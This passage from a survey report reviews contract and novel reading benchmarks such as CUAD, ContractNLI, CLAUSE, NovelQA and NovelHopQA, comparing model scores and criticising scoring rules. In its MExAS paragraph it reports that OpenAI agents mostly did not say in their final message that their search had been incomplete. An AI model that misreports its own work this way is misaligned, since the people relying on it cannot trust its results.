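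Splitting contracts into pieces still worked with a later model. Klem and Al (2025), in *LLMs for LLMs*, gave overlapping chunks to Qwen-2, a small general-purpose model that they hadn't trained on contracts. Human judges marked about 250 more answers correct for Qwen-2 than for DeBERTa. Only 34 of those were for questions where the contract had a relevant clause, so most of the improvement came from correctly answering that there wasn't one.

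### Whole contracts in one prompt

By 2025, models could read an entire contract at once. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on full contracts in *ContractEval*, counting versions of the same model with reasoning on and off separately. They told each model to act as a junior legal assistant and return only the sentences that answered the question, or "no related clause" if there were none.

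They also changed the matching rule. An answer was correct only if it contained all of the labelled text, with no penalty for extra text. Under this rule, the model that left out the exception in the liability clause would fail, and the one that added a sentence would pass.

The table gives results, in per cent, for the four proprietary models and the open-weight model with the highest F1. Liu and colleagues reported F1 and F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall. The recall and precision are calculated from F1 and F2, assuming that both scores were pooled over all questions.

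| Model | F1 | Recall | Precision | Average Jaccard similarity | Wrongly answered "no related clause" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.4 | 70 | 59 | 43.5 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.1 | 69 | 60 | 47.2 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 54.0 | 49 | 59 | 39.1 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3 | 62 | 45 | 45.8 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.7 | 71 | 38 | 50.6 | 1.1 |

GPT-4.1 failed on about 31% of the questions that had a relevant clause, but it wrongly answered "no related clause" on only 7%. On the other 24%, it returned some but not all of the labelled text. It may have missed a second clause elsewhere in the contract, or found the right clause and stopped a few words early. The score doesn't distinguish between these two errors, although only the first is a failure to find evidence.

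Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never overlooked a category completely, and its recall was as good as GPT-4.1's. Its F1 was lower because it returned text for roughly half of the questions where the annotators had marked nothing. A model can have a low rate of "no related clause" answers simply because it nearly always returns something. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, never gave that answer wrongly, but its F1 was only 18.8%.

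Reasoning lowered F1 for most of the Qwen3 models, and Liu and colleagues suggest the models overcomplicated a simple task. The matching rule may better explain some of these drops. With reasoning on, Qwen3 14B's F1 fell from 47.3% to 38.7%, but it wrongly answered "no related clause" less often (11.7% instead of 17.4%) and its Jaccard similarity rose slightly. A model that finds more clauses and quotes them more concisely can lose points if it has to reproduce every labelled word.

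Scores also varied greatly by category. GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of around 90% for governing law and the parties, but close to zero for uncapped liability and joint ownership of intellectual property. A lawyer can find a governing-law clause in seconds, so using the model for that category saves little work.

### Results from 2026

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) has the most recent whole-contract results. Yadav and Gurugubelli ran four models three times on all 510 contracts. GPT-5.2 missed 11.6% of the categories present in a contract and reported 11.8% of the absent ones as present. Gemini 3 Flash missed 4.5% of the present categories but reported 19.1% of the absent ones as present.

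These figures are per category, so a model gets credit for a category even if it finds only one of three relevant clauses. Yadav and Gurugubelli therefore had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare the extracted text with the gold text. It rejected about half of the extractions from both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. After these rejections, GPT-5.2 was right on 42.6% of the categories that were present, and Gemini 3 Flash on 46.9%.

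The true figures could be much higher. The judging model had to reject an answer if either text contained an exception that the other lacked, so quoting more of the contract than the annotators did could count as an error. Nobody checked its judgments against a lawyer's. Still, as in ContractEval, models usually detect that a contract has a certain kind of clause but often return different text from what the lawyers marked.

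No whole-contract results were found for the newest models. The closest are in *MExAS*, where Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026) tested three agents that could search files and run code. They took CUAD's labelled clauses out of their contracts, removed duplicates and very short clauses, and put the remaining 8,306 in one collection. The agents had to return every clause in a given category, and all three had very high recall. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the collection's size, which at roughly 700,000 tokens is about the same as a model's context window.

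The task is also easier than searching whole contracts, because the collection includes only text that lawyers had marked and leaves out the other 90% of each contract. The agents also did worse on most of the study's other collections, many of which were much larger. Across all ten collections, average recall was 69.6% for GPT-6-Astra and 81.9% for Claude Opus 5.5. In 184 of 200 runs, the OpenAI agents didn't acknowledge in their final message that the search had been incomplete, which a lawyer would need to know.

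Some published "CUAD" scores involve no searching. For example, *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, uses a version from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests. The model reads one clause and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether it grants a licence to the licensee's affiliates. A high score on this version shows that a model can recognise a clause once it has been found.

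### Inconsistent labels, and clauses that depend on each other

Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) considered CUAD for *LexGLUE*, their collection of legal tests, but left it out, partly because its labels vary in length even within a category. In the parties category, some labels are just a company's name, while others are a phrase explaining how the contract will refer to the companies. Some give only a role such as "Franchisee", and some consist of blanks where a company had removed confidential details.

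Chalkidis and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the task, in which they gave models only paragraphs that contained an answer, so the models just had to mark where it began and ended. The models still scored only about 10% to 20% on word-level F1. Missed paragraphs can't explain these low scores, which Chalkidis and colleagues attributed to the inconsistent labels and the limited number of examples.

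CUAD's own scoring is more forgiving, since half of the words are enough for a match. For the parties to a contract, Hendrycks and colleagues also accepted any passage that contained the labelled text. This helps when the label is a name and the model returns a sentence, but not the other way round. It also doesn't help when the labels are incomplete. Klem and Al found that Qwen-2 typically listed all the parties, while the gold answer often included only some of them.

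Better labels would make CUAD a more accurate test of finding clauses, but it would still not test whether a model can combine them. For example, page 4 of a contract might bar a distributor from selling rival products, while page 60 allows it to keep selling one rival brand. CUAD puts such restrictions and their exceptions in separate categories, so a model can get full marks by finding each clause without working out that the distributor may sell that brand. ContractNLI tests whether a model can judge what distant clauses jointly imply.

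## ContractNLI: contract evidence that lies pages apart

For *ContractNLI*, Koreeda and Manning (2021) collected 607 non-disclosure agreements. They wrote 17 statements to check against every agreement, for example that the recipient may share some confidential information with its employees, or that some obligations survive the end of the agreement.

For each statement, a model decides whether the contract entails it (makes it true), contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Researchers call this task natural language inference (the "NLI" in the name). If the contract entails or contradicts the statement, the model must also pick out the evidence from a list of predefined spans, each a sentence or a list item. An average contract has about 78 spans. Most verdicts rest on one or two of them, and a few on as many as nine.

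If a contract makes the same point twice, the annotators marked both places, so a model doesn't lose credit for citing the later one, which can happen in Qasper. The marked spans also had to make sense by themselves, so if a list item reads "(ii) not copy it", the annotators also marked the opening line that shows who must not copy what. This rule probably accounts for a good part of the separated evidence in the dataset, since other list items can come between the opening line and the marked item.

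A researcher in computational linguistics annotated the contracts with two crowd workers, and paralegals reviewed the statements. The researcher read most of the test contracts in full to catch spans the workers had missed, but only reviewed what the workers had marked in the training contracts, so missed spans are more likely there.

The contracts are short, averaging about 2,250 tokens, or three to four pages, and the longest has about 11,500. Distance mattered in 2021 because BERT, the model that Koreeda and Manning built on, could process at most 512 tokens at a time. About 86% of the contracts were longer than that, so evidence from opposite ends of one could not fit into a single window. Current models can process a whole contract at once.

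### Finding one span and finding all of them

Koreeda and Manning trained BERT to give each span a probability of being evidence. Sorting the spans by probability produces a list that a lawyer could read from the top, and they scored this list with mean average precision (mAP). To get the average precision for one verdict, go down the list and, at each gold span, note what share of the spans so far are gold. Then average those shares. With R gold spans, the k-th of which appears at rank r(k),

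AP = (1/R) × [1/r(1) + 2/r(2) + … + R/r(R)].

The mean over many verdicts is the mAP. A perfect list scores 1.

Average precision gives a lot of credit for ranking one gold span first, so a list can score higher even when the lawyer must read more of it to see all the evidence. Suppose a verdict has two gold spans. A list with them at ranks 1 and 5 scores (1/1 + 2/5)/2, or 0.70, and the lawyer must read five spans to see both. A list with them at ranks 2 and 3 scores (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, but the lawyer needs to read only three.

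To test whether distance makes evidence harder to find, the researchers checked the 61 development contracts for gold spans separated by other text. They found such spans in 28% of contract-statement pairs, and 81% of the contracts had at least one such pair. Separated evidence had an mAP of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for continuous evidence, although the researchers had expected separated evidence to score worse.

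They also counted how many spans a reader would have to go through to reach one gold span and to reach all of them. They did this for two versions of the model, which differed in how much of the preceding text each span was sure to have in its window:

| Preceding text | Evidence | Gold spans | mAP | Spans read to reach one | Spans read to reach all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | Continuous | 2.64 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 3.82 |
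| 128 tokens | Separated | 2.34 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 3.84 |
| 64 tokens | Continuous | 2.64 | 0.89 | 1.16 | 4.33 |
| 64 tokens | Separated | 2.34 | 0.94 | 1.01 | 4.85 |

With 64 tokens, the top span was nearly always gold when the evidence was separated, which explains the high mAP. But reaching all of the evidence took 4.85 spans, compared with 4.33 for continuous evidence. The separated cases also had fewer gold spans to find, so the difference in irrelevant spans is larger. A reader would go through about 2.5 of them in the separated cases and 1.7 in the continuous ones. With 128 tokens, the totals look the same, but there are still 1.5 irrelevant spans in the separated cases and 1.2 in the continuous ones.

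The list example shows how a model can find one span of evidence and miss another. A span like "(ii) not copy it" is easy to recognise as evidence about copying, but the opening line, "The Recipient agrees that it shall", could introduce any list of obligations and counts as evidence only because of the item that follows. If the two spans are in different windows, the model has no way to connect them. A model that reads the whole contract at least has both in its input.

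Distance had only a weak effect. Among separated cases, a wider gap went with more reading before all the evidence turned up, but the correlation was only 0.205. That is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.015), but distance accounts for only about 4% of the variation in rank. Koreeda and Manning mention spans that are pages apart, but they also count a gap of one sentence as separated, and they don't report how many gaps are long.

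### An exception that reverses a rule

Missing a list's opening line rarely changes the verdict, but missing an exception can reverse it. Suppose page 1 of an agreement bars the recipient from disclosing confidential information to anyone, but page 4 makes an exception for professional advisers. The statement to judge is that the recipient may share some of the information with some third parties. A reader who saw only page 1 would conclude that the contract contradicts the statement, when in fact the contract entails it because of the exception on page 4.

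The 2021 model reached a verdict for each window and then averaged the verdicts, giving more weight to windows that seemed to contain more evidence. Here, the page 1 window would favour contradiction and the page 4 window entailment. The average depends on the model's confidence in each verdict and each window's weight, so it can't reflect the fact that page 4 overrides page 1.

A model can still get this case right without reading page 4. Most non-disclosure agreements allow some sharing, so a model can learn from its training contracts that "entailed" is the usual verdict on this statement. Koreeda and Manning therefore split the accuracy results by whether the correct verdict was the more common or the less common one for that statement, leaving out "not mentioned". Without a distant exception, the model got 98% of the more common verdicts and 72% of the less common ones right. With a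 distant exception, those figures were 90% and 0%.

That zero rests on very few cases. The 61 contracts and 17 statements make 1,037 pairs, of which about 73 (7%) had a distant exception. Only 6% of those had the rarer verdict, or about four cases, and the count falls to two or three if the 7% leaves out statements that the contract doesn't mention. The result is consistent with a model falling back on the usual verdict, but four cases are too few to establish that. Exceptions within a single span also lowered accuracy on the rarer verdict, from 77% to 40%, so distance is only part of the problem.

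Koreeda and Manning also looked at verdicts that depend on a definition elsewhere in the contract. For example, an agreement may let the recipient share information with its "Representatives", and only the definition shows whether these include outside advisers. Accuracy was about the same with and without such references, and they concluded that the references made the task no harder. However, none of the cases with a reference had the rarer verdict, so a model that ignored the definition and gave the usual verdict would have been right on all of them.

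### With the gold evidence supplied

Koreeda and Manning then gave the models only the gold spans and asked them to choose between "entailed" and "contradicted". F1 for contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.66 for the smaller version of BERT and from 0.49 to 0.62 for the larger one. F1 for entailment stayed at about 0.8.

A good part of the difficulty with contradictions therefore came from finding the evidence and bringing it together. The gold-evidence setting helps with both, because it supplies spans the models missed and puts distant spans in one window. Scores for contradictions varied a lot between training runs, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.66 means little. Even when given all the evidence, both models were far from perfect. They had few contradictions to learn from, and only about one in ten test verdicts is a contradiction.

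### Why the 2021 scores are so high

At 80% recall, the best 2021 models reached about 86% precision on evidence, roughly twice that of a similar model on CUAD. ContractNLI is easier in several ways. Its contracts are shorter, and models choose from ready-made spans instead of deciding where each span starts and ends. The 17 statements are also the same in training and testing, and non-disclosure agreements tend to use standard wording. Even a simple classifier based only on which words a span contained reached an mAP of 0.84.

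In another experiment, the researchers replaced each statement with a meaningless code, so the model could only learn from examples what evidence for each code tended to look like. The larger BERT's mAP fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, and its accuracy on verdicts from 87.5% to 84.9%. A trained model's high score on ContractNLI therefore shows that it has learned these 17 statements well, but not that it can find evidence for a new one.

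### Where current models stand

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, gave ten models the full text of the 123 test contracts and asked for all 17 verdicts at once. The models had no training on the dataset. One of them, Jev, is a classifier that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. The table shows five of the ten, with the percentage of verdicts each got right:

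| Model | All 2,091 verdicts | Entailed (968) | Contradicted (220) | Not mentioned (903) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2 | 91.7 | 61.4 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6 | 90.0 | 71.4 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 55.0 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8 | 93.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| Jev | 77.4 | 86.9 | 77.3 | 67.2 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, since always giving the most common verdict for each statement is right 67% of the time. They are also below the 89% of the best 2021 model. That model probably scored higher because it had learned how these annotators decide borderline cases, not because it understands contracts better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had trained on 423 contracts that the annotators had judged against the same statements.

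*Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) describes an error in one such borderline case. The statement is that the recipient may keep some confidential information after returning or destroying the rest. The contract requires the recipient to return or destroy all of it on request. The model found this clause and described it correctly, so it was not missing any evidence. But it decided that the contract did not say what the recipient could keep afterwards and answered "not mentioned". A lawyer might find that answer somewhat reasonable, but the gold verdict is "contradicted".

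Many of the errors are also consistent rather than random. Zhang and colleagues took 30 contracts, chose one statement for each and asked about it 12 times, varying how they presented the question. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict all 12 times for 28 of the 30 statements, and six of those verdicts were wrong.

Contract length doesn't seem to be the cause. On 93 other contracts, with one statement each, Jev's accuracy fell from 81% for the shortest third to 70% for the longest, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no common trend. With about 31 contracts in each third, this test could miss a small effect.

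Giving a model the whole contract doesn't guarantee a better verdict either. *RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) compared whole contracts with passages chosen by a keyword search and Jev, which totalled about 800 tokens, roughly a third of an average contract. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning off or minimal. On 100 contracts, they were right 80.25% of the time with either input. On 22 others, they scored 78.3% with the whole contract and 79.8% with the passages. With keyword search alone, they scored about 77% to 78%.

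A third of a contract can easily contain all the evidence for a verdict that rests on one or two spans, so this near-tie is unsurprising. For the same reason, verdict accuracy can't measure how well a system handles the minority of cases where the evidence is far apart. Dechtiar and colleagues didn't report those cases separately.

A contract's wording may affect model accuracy more than its length does. In *HARDEN* (2026), Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite test cases to make them harder without changing the right answer. On ContractNLI, the accuracy of three Qwen3.5 models fell by 15.6% on average. The researchers tried up to 44 rewrites of each case and kept the one that models did worst on, so some drop was inevitable. People checked whether the right answers had stayed the same on the study's other two benchmarks but not on ContractNLI, so some of the rewritten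 contracts may no longer support the labeled answer.

Researchers pay much less attention to evidence than to verdicts. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their study. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) uses the marked spans to test whether a model trained only on verdicts can recover the evidence behind them. This matters in practice because companies routinely keep their contract decisions, while someone has to commission evidence marking separately. The training contracts alone have 559,215 yes-or-no markings of spans, compared with 7,191 verdicts. No evidence scores have been found for the leading models, and no verdict scores for the newest ones, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

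### CLAUSE: planted contradictions

ContractNLI includes cases where a contract contradicts a given statement. Two parts of a contract can also contradict each other, and a reader can notice this only by comparing them, so these contradictions are a natural test of finding scattered evidence. According to *ContraVis* (2026), a study of software for reviewing contracts, no public benchmark collects contradictions that occur naturally in whole contracts, so researchers have to plant them.

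In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce 7,514 altered contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI. Of these, 3,776 contain a total of 12,448 changes that conflict with another part of the same contract. In the rest, the changes conflict with US law. In one example from the instructions to Gemini, Section 4 allows 45 days to pay an invoice, but Section 12 charges a late fee after 30.

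For each change, Gemini recorded the new text, the passage it conflicts with and an explanation. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then discarded any change that didn't create a clear conflict. Three language-processing researchers checked a sample and accepted 98.58% of it.

CLAUSE doesn't control how far apart the conflicting passages are, and its checking instructions allow both to be in the same place. It therefore can't show whether distance makes a contradiction harder to find.

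In the main test, Roy Choudhury and colleagues asked four models to list and explain every contradiction in a contract. A planted change counted as found if the model quoted at least one sentence of it. The table gives the results for direct conflicts between sections, when the models had no worked example. "Missed" is the percentage of planted changes that a model didn't find, and "extra" is the percentage of its quoted passages that didn't match any planted change.

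| Model | Missed, CUAD contracts | Extra, CUAD contracts | Missed, ContractNLI contracts | Extra, ContractNLI contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.0 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3 | 75.6 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.7 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.8 | 79.7 | 49.1 | 66.0 |

All four models missed more in the CUAD contracts, which are much longer, although the two sets also differ in other ways. The true miss rates may be lower because the scoring seems to accept only the passage that Gemini altered. A contradiction involves two passages, and nothing in the contract shows which one was altered. If Gemini altered Section 4, a model that quoted Section 12 and explained the conflict could get one miss and one extra for a correct answer. Some of the other extras may be real flaws that were already in the contract.

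In a simpler test, the researchers showed the models altered and original contracts and asked whether each contained any discrepancy. For direct conflicts in CUAD contracts, GPT-4o mini was right only 34.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its precision and recall imply that it answered "yes" for 52% of the altered contracts and about 83% of the originals. Poor reading could reduce accuracy to chance but not below it, so something other than the planted conflicts must have influenced its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for at least 90% of both the altered and the original contracts.

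The models' explanations are the best evidence of whether they found both sides of a conflict. Two judging models gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity but only around 2 for completeness, averaged over all kinds of planted flaw. The low completeness scores could mean that the models often spotted an odd clause without finding the clause it conflicts with, but they could also mean that the models found both and didn't explain the conflict fully. All four models are now old, and we found no CLAUSE results for current ones.

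## NovelQA: where in a novel the evidence lies

NarrativeQA, the first large set of questions about whole books and film scripts, does not record where in a story the evidence lies. Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues (*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge*, 2017) matched 1,567 stories with their plot summaries on Wikipedia, then paid online workers to write questions and answers from the summaries alone.

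The workers never saw the stories, which average about 60,000 tokens. This kept the work affordable and stopped them from basing questions on single sentences in the stories. It also produced some questions with very scattered evidence, because a summary brings together events that are far apart in the story. One question asks which injury leads to Jacob's death in the film *Jacob's Ladder*. The script shows an attacker stabbing him early on, but only the ending reveals that he died of the wound.

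It is unclear how common such questions are. Kočiský and colleagues checked three film scripts by hand and found that most questions needed several paragraphs, and some needed passages from different parts of the script. The systems of the time gained almost nothing from the full stories. A system given the 20 passages most similar to the question scored 14.0 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while one given only the question scored 13.2. Without labels showing which passages held the evidence, the researchers couldn't tell how often the search step had missed the right passages and how often the model had misread them.

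### Questions from people who knew the book

For *NovelQA*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2025) had annotators write questions directly from novels. Most annotators were students of English literature, and they chose novels they had already read. The 89 novels average over 200,000 tokens, and 24 are still in copyright. For each question, the annotator wrote a short reference answer and gave the passages that support it. The researchers checked every question and kept 2,305, about 79% of them.

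NovelQA measured human performance by giving 100 of its questions to other readers who knew the books. They scored 90% when writing their own answers and 97% when choosing from four options, so most of the reference answers must be sound.

NovelQA has three types of question:

- Single-hop questions (43%) need one passage, such as what the Colonel smoked in a certain compartment in *Murder on the Orient Express*.
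- Detail questions (22%) also need one passage, but about something too minor to affect the plot, such as how many candles a servant lit for a dinner in *Les Misérables*.
- Multi-hop questions (35%) need several paragraphs or chapters, such as how many times Kitty kisses Walter in *The Painted Veil*.

About half of the questions follow templates that the researchers designed after testing where language models tended to fail, so low scores are partly intended.

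### Counting kisses

When GPT-4 wrote its own answers, it got 63.9% of the single-hop questions right, 37.6% of the detail questions and 32.8% of the multi-hop questions. Claude 2.1 scored 65.5%, 37.7% and 30.3%. The multi-hop scores reflect difficulty with counting as well as with scattered evidence, because most of the multi-hop questions (463 of 807) are counting questions like the one about Kitty. GPT-4 got 21.2% of those right and Claude 2.1 got 17.1%. The published figures imply that both models scored just under 50% on the remaining multi-hop questions, so counting accounts for about half of the gap between single-hop and multi-hop questions.

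As with SciTrek's totals, a model that misses one kiss gets the wrong count, but a model can also find every kiss and add them up wrongly. The models in this test had to answer in a few words, so they had no room to list the kisses first. Wang and colleagues report miscounting as a separate, common error.

A similar subgroup lowers the score on detail questions. About 40% of detail questions concern the meaning of a sentence or phrase, and many of these paraphrase a sentence and ask which chapter contains it. GPT-4 scored 12.9% on the meaning questions and about 55% on the other detail questions. As in NoLiMa, a paraphrase gives the model few words to search for. A model could also find the sentence but name the wrong chapter.

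The researchers then asked the models to quote their evidence, and had GPT-4 grade from 0 to 100 whether the quotes were enough to support the answer. GPT-4's own quotes averaged 27.7 and Claude 2.1's averaged 22.3, although both models answered about 46% of the questions correctly. Some of the correct answers probably came without complete evidence. The averages don't show how often this happened, because they include many zeros from models that didn't follow the instructions.

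The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.3% when writing its own answers and 77.9% when choosing from four options. The model dates from 2024, and no NovelQA scores for current models were found.

### Evidence beyond the first 100,000 tokens

Accuracy fell sharply when the evidence began after the first 100,000 tokens of a novel. The table gives the percentage of correct written answers for the four models Wang and colleagues compared. InternLM2 is an open-weight Chinese model they tested in two sizes. The last column comes from a separate run in which the models received only the questions and the book's title.

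| Model | Context window | Evidence before 100,000 tokens | Evidence after 100,000 tokens | No book, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 53.6 | 32.0 | 34.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | 62.0 | 30.6 | 22.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 200,000 | 37.7 | 18.2 | 14.1 |
| InternLM2 20B | 200,000 | 37.7 | 21.1 | 15.5 |

This result is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 reads, because the researchers cut off the end of any novel that was too long for a model's context window. By their count, 18.4% of the evidence lies beyond 130,000 tokens, where GPT-4 couldn't see it. That is nearly three quarters of all the evidence after 100,000 tokens. On questions about this late evidence, GPT-4 scored about as well as it did on the whole question set without the novels.

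One of the published errors may have the same cause. When asked who Percy Grimm is in Faulkner's *Light in August*, GPT-4 answered that he doesn't appear in the novel. Wang and colleagues list this as an overlooked detail. But Grimm first appears near the end of the long novel, so he may not have been in the text GPT-4 was given.

The drop is more convincing for the other three models, which could take in 200,000 tokens and so missed only about a quarter of the late evidence. If questions are distributed like evidence, then even if Claude 2.1 got every question about that quarter wrong, it scored only about 41% on the other late-evidence questions, well below its 62% for early evidence.

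Differences between the questions could explain part of that remaining drop. Wang and colleagues didn't move any passages, so the early and late columns cover different questions about different books. A quarter of all the evidence lies in the first tenth of a novel, where novelists introduce their characters, and a question about who a character is may be easier than one about a late plot development.

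The researchers also measured distance directly, using the widest gap between any two evidence passages for each multi-hop question. Accuracy tended to be lower when the gap was wider, but the relationship was weak, with rank correlations between −0.18 and −0.25 for the four models in that analysis. Distance need not be the cause. A question with a wide gap is more likely to have lost a passage when the researchers cut off the end of a novel. Counting questions, which lowered the multi-hop scores, probably also have wider gaps than most.

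In novels of 65,000 to 100,000 tokens, which every model could read in full, GPT-4 and both InternLM2 models did worst when the evidence was in the middle. Performance did not decline when the evidence was towards the end.

### Lost in the middle

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, found the same dip in much shorter texts. They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph. They mixed that paragraph with 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system ranked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. Then they asked each question with the answer paragraph at different places in the list. Everything else stayed the same, so any change in accuracy had to come from the position.

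With 20 paragraphs, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no paragraphs, it scored 56.1% from memory, slightly better than when the answer was in the middle of 20. Claude 1.3's accuracy dipped much less, from 59.9% when the answer came first to 55.9%, then back up to 60.1% when it came last.

Wang and colleagues describe the decline they found after 100,000 tokens as a departure from this pattern, but the two results come from texts of very different lengths. The 20 paragraphs came to only about 3,000 tokens, which would fit in the first chapter of most novels, and their middle was around 1,500 tokens in. Each question also needed just one paragraph, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model needs one passage from the start and another from the middle.

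Training can apparently reduce the dip. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained a small model on artificial questions whose answers depended on short segments within texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, to teach it that any position can hold important information. The paper reports that this largely overcame the problem.

On simple searches, newer models no longer seem to do worse when the evidence is in the middle of the text. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on the eight-needle test mean it missed almost nothing there, provided the target replies were spread over the whole conversation. It isn't known whether the same is true of novels, because no 2025 or 2026 results broken down by position within a novel have turned up. There is more evidence on length, and it shows that models from 2024 and early 2025 still did worse on longer texts.

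### NovelHopQA: one to four paragraphs

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied both the length of the text and the number of paragraphs needed to answer a question. The researchers used 83 out-of-copyright novels. GPT-4o mini first picked names, places and objects that came up often in a novel. The researchers took a paragraph that mentioned one of these, and GPT-4o wrote a question about it. They then added a second paragraph that mentioned the same thing along with something related to it, and GPT-4o rewrote the question to require both paragraphs. They repeated this for up to four paragraphs and produced 1,000 questions for each number of paragraphs.

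Models then answered from a continuous excerpt of 64,000, 96,000 or 128,000 tokens that included all the paragraphs, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows the average accuracy of seven models, in per cent. In the retrieval setting, a search step picked seven passages of 350 tokens from the whole novel.

| Paragraphs needed | Gold evidence | 64,000 tokens | 96,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | Retrieval |
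|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 73.5 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 74.7 | 72.0 | 47.2 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 71.9 | 68.9 | 43.8 |

When models are given only the gold evidence, accuracy barely changes as the number of evidence paragraphs rises from one to four, but in the excerpts it drops by about 13 points. The models can evidently combine four paragraphs, so most of the drop comes from having to find them in a long text or from reasoning less well when the text is long. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two best models, fell from 96.2% with four gold paragraphs to 82.5% at 64,000 tokens and 78.6% at 128,000.

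Some of that loss may come from ambiguous questions. GPT-4o wrote each question from a few paragraphs, and ten students checked the questions against those paragraphs rather than the excerpt. If a question asks what a character found in the attic, the paragraph it came from gives one answer, but 128,000 tokens of the same novel may contain another.

The four-paragraph scores are higher than one might expect from the single-paragraph scores. At 64,000 tokens, having to find a single paragraph reduces the average from 94.2% to 86.4%, a loss of about 8%. If a model ran that risk separately for each of four paragraphs and needed all four, it would score about 66%, but the models averaged 73.8%. Perhaps finding one paragraph helps a model find the next, or perhaps it can answer some of these questions with only three of the four.

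The second explanation is plausible because the longer questions reveal much of their answers. One example lists four things that went wrong with a telescope and asks which four malfunctions the team recorded. The model in that example still named only three, so such questions can show when a model misses part of the answer. But a model could put together a good part of the answer from the question.

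Retrieval did far worse than the excerpts, even on questions that needed only one paragraph. A novel mentions its main characters on almost every page, so searching for passages similar to the question returns many irrelevant ones.

None of the seven models is current, and no NovelHopQA scores for newer ones have turned up.

### The same story at different lengths

NovelHopQA's excerpts get longer while the questions stay the same, but every excerpt is at least 64,000 tokens. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues, 2025) compares whole novels with single chapters, which average under 4,000 tokens. It uses 40 novels, ten in each of four length groups from under 32,000 tokens to over 128,000. Models must summarise the plot in one sentence per chapter, give the last known location of every character, and estimate how much time passes in the story.

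These novels have no human annotations. The researchers had each model do the same tasks one chapter at a time, combined the results, and measured their similarity to the model's output from the whole book. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not whether they are correct.

They conclude that none of the seven models, all from early 2025, kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. How much scores fell depended a lot on the task. GPT-4.1's summaries scored 0.80 for the shortest novels and 0.82 for the longest, while DeepSeek V3's fell from 0.75 to 0.30. On character locations, GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.17 for the shortest novels to 0.09 for the longest, and the other three models that could read the longest novels scored 0.05 or less on them.

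The location task has the most scattered evidence of the three, because a model has to find the last mention of every character and ignore the earlier ones. But its scores are low even for short novels, so length can't be the main problem. The chapter-by-chapter results may themselves be poor, because the model carries its list of characters from one chapter to the next, and a mistake in chapter 3 can remain in the list to the end. A longer novel has more chapters where this can happen, which would lower the score even if the model read the whole book perfectly.

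Another part of the study gives clearer evidence that length hurts performance. The researchers sometimes asked about only the first quarter, half or three quarters of the chapters. Removing the rest of the novel improved the scores, most of all when the relevant part was short and the book was long. The evidence was the same either way, so the extra text must have caused the difference. It may have made the relevant passages harder to find, or the model may have failed to identify where the relevant part ended.

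Fiction.liveBench applies the same idea to a question-answering test, using stories from Fiction.live, a website where people write and share fiction. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, each story comes in a range of lengths, from the full original down to nearly the shortest text that keeps the key details. Models answer the same questions at every length. To answer them, a model must work out what characters know, the order of events, and things the story only implies.

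A model that answers correctly from the short version of a story but wrongly from the full one can do the reasoning, so the added length may explain the error. But shortening a story also moves the key details closer together and makes them a larger share of the text, so scope and dispersion change along with length.

The latest scores found for this report are from 2025. At 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3 scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*. The Decoder also reported that on longer texts, o3's accuracy declined and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was steadier.

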